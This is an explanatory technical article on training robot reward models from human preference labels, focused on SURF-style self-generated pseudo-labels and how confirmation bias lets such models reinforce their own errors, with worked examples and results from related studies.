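# Training a robot's reward model on preference labels it generated itself: the risk of circularity and the safeguards

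## How does a robot learn from preferences, and what is a self-generated label?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way to train a robot that suits tasks people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or specify with a formula. A person watches pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. From these choices, a neural network called the reward model learns to score every state and action, and the robot then learns by trial and error to get a high total score. The main drawback is the work of judging the pairs. Several methods try to reduce this work by having the reward model label some of the pairs itself and then training it on these self-generated labels.

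In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to open a window using 400 labelled comparisons, collected ten at a time. Each comparison was between two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour recorded as states and actions, in this case about 50 time steps long. The arm's behaviour was also stored in a buffer, from which a program could draw as many further pairs as needed. The researchers drew 100 unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. The reward model, partly trained on the labels collected so far, predicted which segment would be preferred in each unlabelled pair, and the researchers used its high-confidence predictions as labels to train it further. The risk is that when the model is wrong about a pair, it is trained on its own error.

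The imbalance can be greater on physical robots. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Sawyer arm that learned to lift a banana using 5 human labels and 2,000 unlabelled pairs, and to open a drawer using 10 labels and 3,000 pairs.

### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep neural networks, and the procedure has kept roughly the same shape since:

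1. The policy, which is the robot's learned rule for choosing actions, acts in its environment. The states and actions go into a buffer.
2. A program draws pairs of segments from the buffer, often favouring pairs on which several reward models disagree.
3. A person watches the two segments as video clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The answer is a preference label. Pairs that the person declines drop out.
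4. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the cycle starts again.

The person sees very little of what the robot does. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over each answer. Their answers covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels came close to matching ordinary training on the true reward. The reward model makes this possible by extending a few hundred judgements to every step the robot takes.

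The cycle has to repeat because people can compare only the behaviour the policy has shown so far, and that behaviour keeps changing during training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

### From a comparison to a score

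A preference label concerns a whole segment, while the policy needs a score for every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the score that the reward model gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and add up the scores over each segment to get totals $R_A$ and $R_B$. The model then takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

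$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. The scores have no natural zero, so adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change any prediction, as long as the two segments are equally long.

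Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the set of labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$ if the person picked A, the reverse if the person picked B, and both are one half for a tie.

Suppose two segments have three steps each. The reward model scores the steps of A at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which total 2.0, and the steps of B at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which total 1.0. The margin is 1.0, so the model predicts a probability of about 0.73 that a person prefers A. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the margin a little. If the person picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the margin, with a gradient nearly three times as large. The model can't learn from one choice which of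 the steps mattered, only from many comparisons in which similar steps appear in different segments.

The 0.73 is the model's confidence in its preferred segment. Confidence measures how far apart the two totals are, not how often the model is right. A network can score two segments 5 points apart, which gives a confidence above 99%, and still rank them in the wrong order.

### PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues trained their policies with algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because old scores go out of date as the reward model changes. This wastes a lot of robot and human time. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. PEBBLE rescores the entire buffer every time the reward model changes, so the scores stay current.

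PEBBLE also adds a period of exploration without human feedback at the start of training. An untrained robot flails, and a person comparing two clips of flailing has little basis for preferring one. During exploration, the policy is rewarded for reaching states far from those already in the buffer (the reward is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest stored state). After 10,000 steps, the clips show a wider range of behaviour, so the first comparisons provide more information. The reward model is small, an ensemble of three networks that train in parallel on the same labels.

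With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the performance of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. On the hardest task, a four-legged walker, rescoring the buffer improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further. The researchers also provided preferences themselves, teaching a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. No experiment needed more than an hour of human time.

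Many later methods build on PEBBLE. SURF replaces only its reward-learning step. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also builds on PEBBLE, adding a learned correction to a rough reward that the designer supplies in advance.

### Scripted teachers

Most of the comparisons in this literature come from a program, partly because human labeling would take too long. On two of its robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE used up to 50,000 comparisons. At four seconds each, that is about 55 hours of watching clips for a single training run, and researchers usually want five or ten runs per method to average out luck. So they use a scripted teacher, which adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and prefers the larger total, and they treat its answers as human labels. They can also use the true reward to check the finished policy, whereas no such formula exists when a real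 person's taste defines the task. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) notes that most preference research in robotics still uses such an oracle because of cost.

A teacher who is never wrong is a generous assumption. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six scripted teachers, of which only the first, the oracle, always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Each of the others departs from it in one respect:

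- the stochastic teacher chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry odds;
- the mistaken teacher reverses one answer in ten;
- the skipping teacher discards pairs in which neither segment achieves much;
- the "equal" teacher declares a tie when the totals are close;
- the myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip.

PEBBLE did fairly well with the teachers whose labels were correct but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. Researchers still usually use the oracle as the teacher.

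How well does the oracle stand in for people? Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked 50 people to label each pair and took the majority answer, for a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Policies trained on the crowd's labels and on the oracle's labels performed almost identically until the last round of feedback, at step 190,000 of 500,000. Then they separated. From that point on, the crowd-trained walker averaged 61% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward when standing, against 96% for the oracle-trained one; the figures for walking were 80% and 91%. The researchers' explanation is that people find it harder to choose once both clips look nearly right. I would add some weight to a duller explanation as well

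The evaluation used the same task reward that determined the oracle's answers, so any difference between that formula and what people had in mind counted against the people.

In the PEBBLE experiments, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a person, it learned to use both legs. A scripted teacher could not have corrected this, because it labels using the same hand-written reward, which the one-legged gait already satisfies.

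Experiments on a physical robot may still rely on synthetic labels. Cao and colleagues ran their policies on a real Franka arm, but had trained them in simulation on synthetic labels. Five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons for a separate, simulated window-opening task, but the screen showed them each segment's total reward as a reference.

### What makes a label self-generated

A reward model can label a pair of segments that neither a person nor a scripted teacher has compared. It scores both segments, and a program records the one with the higher total as the better. This record is a self-generated label if it is then used in the loss of the same reward model. Papers usually call it a pseudo-label.

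In the three-step example above, the model gave segment A a probability of 0.73. The self-generated label is $y_A = 1$, the same value a person's choice of A would have put into the loss, so it doesn't record the model's remaining doubt. The label depends only on the two segments and the model's current parameters, so it can change when the parameters do. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning the preferences of individual users, handles this by alternating between training and labelling. The reward model first trains on labelled comparisons alone, then labels more pairs. A fresh copy with random starting weights trains on both kinds of label, then replaces the old self-generated labels with its own.

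Two other operations look similar to generating preference labels. One is the rescoring in PEBBLE, whose full name includes the phrase "relabeling experience". The reward model assigns a reward to each stored step, and the policy trains on those rewards, but they never enter the reward model's loss. If the reward model is wrong, the policy learns the wrong thing, but rescoring does not make the reward model more confident in its error.

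The other is using a finished scorer to rank data for a policy. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that compares segments with demonstrations to measure how far each one advances a task, then turns the measurements into preferences. The system fine-tunes the policy on those preferences, so the policy can inherit the scorer's mistakes, but the scorer doesn't learn from the preferences. Some methods have no reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), for example, uses preference labels to train the policy directly.

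The word "pseudo-label" is also broader than "self-generated label" as defined here. The Sawyer arm that lifted the banana learned from pseudo-labels too, but the method produced them by applying optimal transport to video. Optimal transport is a mathematical way of measuring how closely two collections of data match. A reward model trained on such labels learns from a machine's output, but not from labels it generated itself.

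## How does a reward model label its own training data?

SURF, the method behind the window-opening arm, trains a reward model on labels the model generated itself, and later work on self-labeling usually builds on it. SURF keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase, buffer rescoring and policy-learning algorithm.

The method comes from image classification. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, trained a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Whenever the classifier was at least 95% confident about an unlabelled image, they took its answer as the label and trained it to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. With four labelled images for each of ten classes, the classifier reached about 89% accuracy. Predicting a preference is also classification, where the two classes are "A is better" and "B is better".

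### One training step

Each update of the reward model in SURF goes as follows:

1. A program draws a batch of pairs that the teacher has labelled, and four times as many pairs that nobody has.
2. The reward model generates a label for each unlabelled pair.
3. The program drops every unlabelled pair on which the model's confidence doesn't exceed a threshold.
4. It trims all the remaining segments a little, at random. This is temporal cropping, the method's second ingredient.
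5. The reward model trains on the teacher's labels and its own together.

SURF doesn't store the self-generated labels but predicts them again at every update.

Write $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on a single pair, $(A, B, y)$ for a pair with the teacher's label, and $(C, D)$ for an unlabelled pair. The combined loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A,B,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(c>\tau)\;\ell(C,D,\hat y)\big]$$

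Here $\hat y$ is the self-generated label, $c$ is the model's confidence in it, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(c>\tau)$ equals 1 if the confidence exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

The loss weight $\lambda$ is 1, so a self-generated label that passes the threshold counts as much, on average, as one from the teacher. Pairs that fail the threshold still count as zeros in the average loss over self-labeled pairs, so this second term has little influence early in training, when the model is confident about few pairs, and more as its confidence grows. Sohn and colleagues noticed the same effect in their classifier and suggested that it automatically gives the model a natural curriculum.

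Park and colleagues set the threshold at 0.999 for three tasks and 0.99 for the others. A confidence of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 points between the two totals, and 0.999 requires a gap of 6.9. The three-step example from the previous section, with a confidence of 0.73, falls well short of both thresholds. But real segments are much longer. Over 50 or 60 steps, with each step scored between −1 and 1, an average difference of less than a tenth of a point per step is enough for 99% confidence.

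Each batch contains four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. The program draws the unlabelled pairs from a larger pool, which it fills at random with 100 pairs per label, or 10 when the total budget is 1,000 labels or more. It sends the teacher the pairs on which the three reward models disagree most. The teacher therefore mostly labels hard comparisons, while the reward model labels those that are already easy for it.

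### Why train on an answer the model already gives?

If the model is 99% sure that C is better, labelling C as better seems to add almost nothing. A reviewer raised this point, according to *PbRL*, a reader's notes on the paper's peer review. The reply was that high confidence thresholds are well established in semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data.

The arithmetic supports the reviewer's puzzlement. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model already gives to the labelled answer. This is 0.27 for a teacher's label that the model expected with probability 0.73, but only 0.01 for a self-generated label just over the 0.99 threshold. However, each self-generated label always pushes the model towards a wider margin, and thousands of small pushes can add up. Park and colleagues describe the effect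 as entropy minimisation, or training a model to give answers close to 0 or 1 on unlabelled data. They regard this as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on how many of the answers are right, and the paper measures task performance, not the accuracy of the self-generated labels.

Temporal cropping makes the gradients larger. The reward model predicts the label from the full pair, but the loss applies to the trimmed pair, where its confidence may be much lower. Suppose the arm reaches the window handle in the last ten steps of segment C, and those steps account for most of a 5-point margin. The confidence is above 99%, so the pair stays in the training set. If the crop removes those ten steps, the margin might fall to 0.5 and the confidence to 0.62. The gradient is then 0.38, more than fifty times as large as for the full pair. Training raises the scores of the earlier steps, when the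 arm was approaching the handle.

### Temporal cropping

SURF crops the teacher's pairs in the same way. The teacher compares clips of 50 steps, and the program stores each clip with five extra steps at either end. At each update, it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from each 60-step segment at separate random starting points, and reuses the original label, so one comparison yields many slightly different training examples. Both stretches must have the same length because the model adds up scores, and a longer stretch could score higher just by having more steps.

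Cropping relies on the assumption that a person who prefers one clip would still prefer it if it were slightly shifted, shortened or lengthened. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that small changes can reverse a preference. In its example, one car drives smoothly but fails to avoid a pedestrian, while another drives crookedly but avoids the pedestrian. Anyone would prefer the second, but without the fatal step the smooth drive is better. The paper calls this the similarity trap. Cropping can cause it because a crop may omit up to ten of the steps the teacher saw and include up to five that the teacher didn't.

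Kang and colleagues test the worry only indirectly. They multiplied the robot's state by a random factor within half a percent of 1, instead of cropping, and compared three methods that train the reward model to give consistent predictions under such changes. All three did at least about as well as plain self-labelling on two locomotion tasks, but did poorly on two manipulation tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the precision that handling objects requires. The experiments used only three runs per task, and STRAPPER itself keeps temporal cropping.

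In the SURF paper, Park and colleagues tested cropping on a simulated two-legged walker with 100 labels, letting the length vary by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps in either direction. Every setting improved on PEBBLE, although 20 did slightly worse than 10. Randomly rescaling the state also helped, but less than cropping, and adding random noise to the state hurt performance. Combining either method with cropping did no better than cropping alone.

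### What SURF achieved

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six manipulation tasks from Meta-world, a standard set of simulated robot-arm problems, and on three locomotion tasks, with five runs of each. The label budget was 400 to 10,000 for manipulation and 100 or 1,000 for locomotion, and a scripted teacher gave all the labels. With the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks, and on four of them it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. It also did better than PEBBLE in locomotion.

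The best-known result is for the Meta-world task Window Open. SURF matched training on the true reward with 400 labels, while PEBBLE had used 2,500 to do so, about six times as many. This ratio somewhat overstates SURF's advantage. Lee and colleagues used 10-step clips in the PEBBLE experiment, so their teacher compared 50,000 steps of behaviour in total, while SURF's teacher compared 40,000 steps using 50-step clips. Also, 2,500 was the smallest budget that Lee and colleagues listed for any Meta-world task, not a measured minimum.

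The direct comparison on the same clips and labels is more informative. With a few hundred labels on a manipulation task, SURF succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts and PEBBLE in about 50%.

SURF also worked when the robot saw only camera images. With 200 labels, the walker performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But here Park and colleagues used one unlabelled pair per labelled pair instead of four, and on all tasks but one they cut the weight of the self-generated labels to a tenth. They evidently found that image-based reward models needed to rely less on self-generated labels.

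Later attempts to reproduce the gain have had mixed results. Kang and colleagues found that plain self-labelling with a fixed threshold improved on PEBBLE in two locomotion tasks. In 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *STAR*. They ran the public code for SURF and PEBBLE on six tasks with an error-free teacher, and expressed each score as a fraction of what soft actor-critic achieved with the true reward. SURF averaged 0.43 and PEBBLE 0.53. SURF scored lower in both locomotion (0.55 against 0.70) and manipulation (0.31 against 0.36).

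Some of the label budgets were smaller than in the original experiments, for example 100 labels for Window Open instead of 400. That doesn't explain the reversal well, because SURF is supposed to help most when labels are scarce. The reversal could also come from differences in tuning. Bai and colleagues were proposing a competing method and had less reason to find the best settings for SURF, just as Park and colleagues had less reason to find the best ones for PEBBLE. SURF's gain seems real under the settings its designers chose but may not hold under others.

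### Which parts and settings mattered

Most of the ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method at a time, used the walker with 100 labels. With self-generated labels but no cropping, the walker learned considerably faster than with PEBBLE and ended up walking considerably better. Cropping alone also helped, and combining the two worked best. Park and colleagues found the same pattern on Window Open with 400 labels and on a hammering task with 10,000.

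On the walker, SURF outperformed PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 human labels, and the gain was largest at 50 and 100. A reward model trained on so few human labels has the most to gain from extra data, but the labels it generates are also the least trustworthy. The result is therefore encouraging, at least for this one task.

The settings mattered in different degrees:

- With thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 the walker did about equally well, but at 0.95, the value Sohn and colleagues had used for images, it did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that a choice between two classes may need a higher threshold than a choice among many.
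- One, two or four unlabelled pairs per labelled pair made little difference. At seven, again the value from image classification, performance dropped slightly. Park and colleagues expect that the reward model was overfitting to the unlabelled data, that is, fitting its own labels too closely.
- The loss weight had the largest effect of the three. They tried 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, kept the simple choice of 1, and noted that more tuning would probably improve the results.

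Without a true reward to check against, someone teaching a robot a new task would have to compare such settings by setting aside some of their few human labels for testing, or by watching the robot and judging its behavior themselves.

These ablations leave out a setting named "reward_update", which appears to control how long the reward model trains after each round of feedback. In the commands that Park and colleagues released, it is 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE on the walker, and 20 and 10 on the hammering task. If it means the same in both programs, SURF's reward model trained for much longer on the walker, and some of the gain there may come from the extra training rather than the extra labels.

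### An accurate teacher who keeps answering

The scripted teacher in these experiments was an oracle, since the released commands set its rates of mistakes, skipped pairs and ties to zero. Every self-generated label therefore came from a reward model that had received only correct labels from the teacher. The main experiments do not show how well SURF works when the teacher is sometimes wrong.

On the Meta-world tasks, the teacher also answered a new batch of questions every 5,000 steps. On Window Open, the 400 labels lasted for 40 rounds, or about 200,000 steps. Each round drew pairs from the robot's growing store of behaviour, concentrating on those where the reward models' predictions differed. If self-labelling had caused errors on which the models' predictions differed, the next round might correct them.

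The teacher's labels may have kept correcting the reward model for as long as it trained on its own labels. Kang and colleagues, who built their program on SURF and PEBBLE, report that the reward model updates only while the feedback budget lasts. If SURF follows the same schedule, its reward model stopped training when the teacher stopped answering, so it never spent a long period learning from its own labels alone.

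Other systems collect the human labels first. In *ARM* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, people mark whether the robot is progressing, regressing or standing still between two moments of a recording. A model trained on these marks then labels a large set of unannotated recordings, and those labels become further training data. SURF's results provide little evidence about this arrangement, because its teacher was still answering questions while the reward model labelled its own data.

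## Why does training on its own labels reinforce a model's errors?

Training a reward model on its own labels makes it more confident in its existing predictions, whether or not they are right. A single pair of segments is enough to show how this follows from the cross-entropy loss.

### The push on one pair

Write $D$ for the margin, $R_A - R_B$, and $\sigma(D) = 1/(1+e^{-D})$ for the probability that the model gives to segment A. With a label $y$, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, the derivative of the loss $\ell$ on the pair is

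$$\frac{d\ell}{dD} = \sigma(D) - y$$

Training moves the margin $D$ in the direction opposite to the derivative of the loss, so each label $y$ changes $D$ by an amount proportional to $y - \sigma(D)$. The effect of that change depends on where $y$ came from.

A hard self-generated label picks the segment that the model already prefers, so $y$ is 1 when $D$ is positive and 0 when $D$ is negative. The push is then

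$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(D)}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

The push always has the same sign as $D$, so the label can widen the margin but can't reverse it. Because the push never reaches zero, training would not settle at any margin.

A soft label records the model's probability instead of its choice. If $y = \sigma(D)$, the push is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Soft labels only have an effect when they differ from the current prediction. In STRAPPER, Kang and colleagues train one network on the human labels, store its probabilities for unlabelled pairs, and train a second network on both sets of labels. The stored labels pull the second network's margin towards the first network's but not past it, so the second network can inherit an error, but the soft labels don't exaggerate it. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) recommends soft labels because a hard label discards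 the labelling model's uncertainty, which makes errors accumulate faster.

A human label that contradicts the model pushes the margin $D$ back towards zero with strength $e^{|D|}/(1+e^{|D|})$, which is $e^{|D|}$ times the strength of the push from a hard self-generated label on the same pair.

| Size of margin | Model's confidence | Push from a self-generated label | Push from a contradicting human label | Ratio |
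|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 148 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.0009 | 0.9991 | 1,097 |

An update on a self-generated label changes the model most when the model is close to guessing. Without a confidence threshold, training would quickly turn a nearly random preference into a firm one. With a high threshold, each update changes the model very little, and the harm depends on the number of updates.

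### An error in two weights

A reward model scores millions of possible pairs with the same parameters, so a push on one pair also changes its answers on others. The smallest example needs two parameters. Suppose a robot arm is learning to close a drawer, and the reward model scores a segment as

$$R = w_1 \times \text{progress} + w_2 \times \text{speed}$$

The person teaching the robot cares only about progress. But in the first few labelled pairs, the faster arm also happened to push the drawer further, so the model has learned weights of (2, 2) for progress and speed.

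In another pair, which is unlabelled, segment A moves the drawer one unit further than segment B, but its arm is 3.5 units slower. The difference between the segments is (+1, −3.5), so the margin is 2 × 1 − 2 × 3.5 = −5. A person would choose A, but the model predicts B with 99.3% confidence, which passes SURF's usual threshold of 0.99.

Each weight moves by the learning rate times the push times the difference in its feature. With a learning rate of 1, chosen to keep the numbers readable, the two kinds of label give:

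- **Self-generated label (B is better):** (2, 2) − 0.0067 × (1, −3.5) ≈ (1.993, 2.023)
- **Human label (A is better):** (2, 2) + 0.9933 × (1, −3.5) ≈ (2.993, −1.477)

Training on the self-generated label slightly lowers the weight on progress and raises the weight on speed by more, so the margin goes from −5 to about −5.09. Training on the human label changes the weights by 148 times as much and reverses the ranking. This step overshoots, because the weight on speed becomes negative. With the much smaller learning rates researchers use in practice, it would only start to move the weights in the right direction.

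The factor of 148 compares two labels on the same pair, which overstates the human label's effect. The size of an update also depends on how different the two segments are. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that, for language-model reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of an update is roughly the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two items in the network's last layer. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates still grew steadily with distance. Pairs that differed only in one decisive mistake tended to get the weakest updates.

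The drawer example has the same property. Suppose the person labels a subtler pair, with a difference of (+0.2, −0.3). The model also gets this pair wrong, by a margin of −0.2, and the human label moves the weights a total distance of about 0.2. The self-generated label on the first pair moves them about 0.024. The human label's step is now about 8 times as large, instead of 148 times, so nine such self-generated labels together move the weights farther than the one human label. Many of the hard comparisons that SURF sends to its teacher are likely to be this close.

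### How many small pushes spread the error

Suppose the model now trains on a thousand labels it generated itself, with no human labels, for pairs with the same difference as the first one. The weights change from (2, 2) to about (1.66, 3.19). The margin on such pairs grows from −5 to about −9.5, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer rises above 99.99%.

The new weights also misrank some pairs unlike any the model trained on. Suppose A makes one unit more progress than B but is 0.8 units slower. The original weights correctly ranked A higher, with a margin of 0.4. The new weights give a margin of about −0.9, so the model now ranks B higher with 71% confidence.

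More wrong labels also become eligible for training. With the original weights, the model was 99% confident in the wrong answer only when the segment with one unit more progress was at least 3.3 units slower. With the new weights, 2 units is enough. Pairs between 2 and 3.3 units now pass the threshold with the wrong label, and training on them pushes the weights further in the same direction.

Labels on other pairs can counteract this. If A is 3.5 units ahead on progress and 1 unit slower, the model correctly scores A higher by a margin of 5, and the self-generated label adds about 0.023 to the weight on progress and subtracts about 0.007 from the weight on speed. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the two weights grow together, so the model becomes more confident but its rankings stay the same. If three quarters of the pairs are of the first kind, four labels add about 0.064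 to the weight on speed and 0.003 to the weight on progress. Which weight grows therefore depends on the mix of unlabelled behaviour, not on the task. Under some conditions, the same mechanism can shrink a wrong weight.

Human labels on similar pairs also limit the drift. Suppose that for each correct human label on the first kind of pair there are twenty self-generated ones, all with equal weight in the loss and no confidence threshold. If training takes small steps from the original weights, the model settles at 95% confidence in the wrong answer, because twenty of the twenty-one labels give that answer. With a threshold of 0.99, the human label pulls the model's confidence below 99%, and the self-generated labels drop out of the loss. Further training on the human label then corrects the error. So the errors most likely to survive in a system like SURF are those on pairs unlike any that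 humans have labeled.

These errors also take longer to correct later, because the strength of the correction from a contradicting human label never exceeds 1, however wrong the model is. With a learning rate of 0.01, bringing a margin of −5 back to zero would take about 45 passes over one such label, and a margin of −9.5 would take about 80.

### Random and systematic errors

People also mislabel pairs, but if their mistakes are random, the model can still learn the right ranking. If a teacher reverses one answer in ten at random, nine in ten labels are still correct for every kind of pair. Given enough labels, the model would settle at about 90% confidence in the right answer, and collecting more labels makes the average more reliable.

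The reward model's own mistakes depend on what the segments contain. In the drawer example, it mislabels every pair in which speed outweighs progress, and those labels all push the weights in the same direction. Using ten times as many unlabelled pairs would produce ten times as many labels with the same error.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, analysed a linear classifier much like the drawer model, with a feature that determines the answer and a spurious one that doesn't. They describe two ways self-training can increase the spurious weight. In the first, the classifier ignores the useful feature entirely. Increasing the spurious weight then makes every prediction more confident, and the loss on unlabelled data rewards only confidence. In the second, the classifier starts out right and extremely confident about most examples.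 Those examples have almost no effect on the weights, so a small group of uncertain examples drives the spurious weight up.

Another experiment tested self-training with neural networks on coloured handwritten digits. In the labelled images, the colour matched the digit 97% of the time, while in the unlabelled images it was unrelated to the digit. A network trained on the labelled images classified 72% of the unlabelled images correctly, and self-training reduced this to 67%. When the colour matched 95% of the time in the labelled images, self-training instead raised accuracy from 82% to 91%, so it doesn't always reinforce errors.

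*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) tested self-training on image classifiers facing unfamiliar data. In one extreme case, the test set was 7,500 ordinary photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, always gets wrong, so every label it started with was wrong. Self-training on these photographs raised its accuracy from 0% to only 0.13%, about the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

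### Confirmation bias

Researchers on self-training call this problem confirmation bias, a term borrowed from psychology. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network itself predicted. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses the term and describes confidence thresholds, such as FixMatch's, as a way to mitigate the problem.

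Arazo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network first learned from the labelled images for ten passes. It then labelled the rest, trained on everything, and replaced its own labels after each pass. With this simple procedure, the network misclassified 11.4% of the validation images when it started with 4,000 human labels and 52.4% when it started with 500.

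A network trained on the 500 human labels alone misclassified about 44% of its test images. Self-labelling therefore seems to have increased the error with 500 labels, but it clearly helped with 4,000, where the network without it had an error of about 19%. The comparison is a little loose because the networks without self-labelling used extra image distortions and different test images.

Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about the images it got wrong rose dramatically during training. This is the closest thing in this literature to a direct observation of self-confirmation. The network used soft labels, which give zero push by the derivation above, but the loss also included a separate term that rewards confident predictions, to stop the network from getting stuck on vague ones. That term pushes predictions towards certainty, much as a hard label does.

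Two changes reduced the error. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The second guarantees that at least 16 of the 100 images in each training batch have human labels. A random batch would contain only about one, because only 500 of the tens of thousands of images have human labels.

| Training method, 500 human labels | Validation error |
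|---|---|
| Simple self-labelling | 52.4% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% |
| Mixup | 32.1% |
| Both | 13.7% |

The batch rule's effect is encouraging for robots, because in SURF one pair in five already has a teacher's label. But the two changes did not work reliably across network architectures. With both in place, a different architecture still had an error of 29.5% at 500 labels. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to stronger confirmation bias, in which the network fitted its own wrong labels and failed to learn the human ones properly. Further regularisation reduced the error to about 11%.

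A later paper, *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), also found that confirmation bias became more severe with fewer human labels. It measured the bias by the accuracy of the self-generated labels at the end of training. The quality of the labels early in training mattered a good deal, and adding better labels from another source helped more before the network had trained for long on its own mistakes. This is a problem for robot learning, where the earliest reward model has seen perhaps ten or twenty comparisons.

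A network's confidence can become misleading even when self-training improves its accuracy. In the experiments in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, self-training on distorted photographs reduced a standard measure of classification error from 76.7% to 50.5%. But the calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 2.3% to 10.6%, and reached 18.7% for the most severe distortions. Filtering labels by confidence therefore becomes less reliable as self-training goes on.

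### The loop in self-rewarding language models

The most detailed measurements of such a loop come from language models. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to solve problems without an answer key. In the version closest to hard self-labelling, the model answers each question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match this answer get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the model trains on these rewards.

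Two of the study's measures describe the loop:

- **Reward noise** is the average difference between the reward an attempt received and the reward it would have received from the answer key. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one and 2 give something else. The program rewards 10 attempts it shouldn't and fails to reward 4 that it should, so the noise is 14/16, or 0.875.
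- **Self-feedback bias** is one minus the average difference between the reward an attempt received and the reward the model would have assigned from its own attempts alone. Under a majority vote by a single model, the two are identical and the bias is 1, the maximum.

A third measure records whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or towards withholding reward from right ones.

The researchers first controlled these quantities artificially by giving a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model rewards based on the true answers to generated arithmetic problems, then corrupting those rewards in various ways. More noise lowered the accuracy the model eventually reached, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same level of noise, errors that depended on the model's own predictions did substantially more harm than errors that didn't. This supports the distinction between systematic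 and random errors more directly than the image experiments do.

The model was then trained on rewards it generated itself. Noise in these rewards accumulated over training and increasingly favoured wrong answers. Average accuracy on the arithmetic test rose from 41.5% to 57.4%, compared with 93.2% for a model trained with the answer key. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%, so it no longer solved many problems that it had sometimes solved before training. After training, this share was barely higher than the average accuracy, so the model must have been giving nearly the same answer to a problem every time, whether or not it was correct.

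To find out which errors mattered most, Tan and colleagues used the answer key to correct some of the rewards during training. Without corrections, this run ended at 57.6% accuracy. Removing 10% of the undeserved rewards raised accuracy to 66.6%, removing half raised it to 83.1%, and removing all of them raised it to 96.0%. Restoring every reward that the program had wrongly withheld raised it only to 74.8%.

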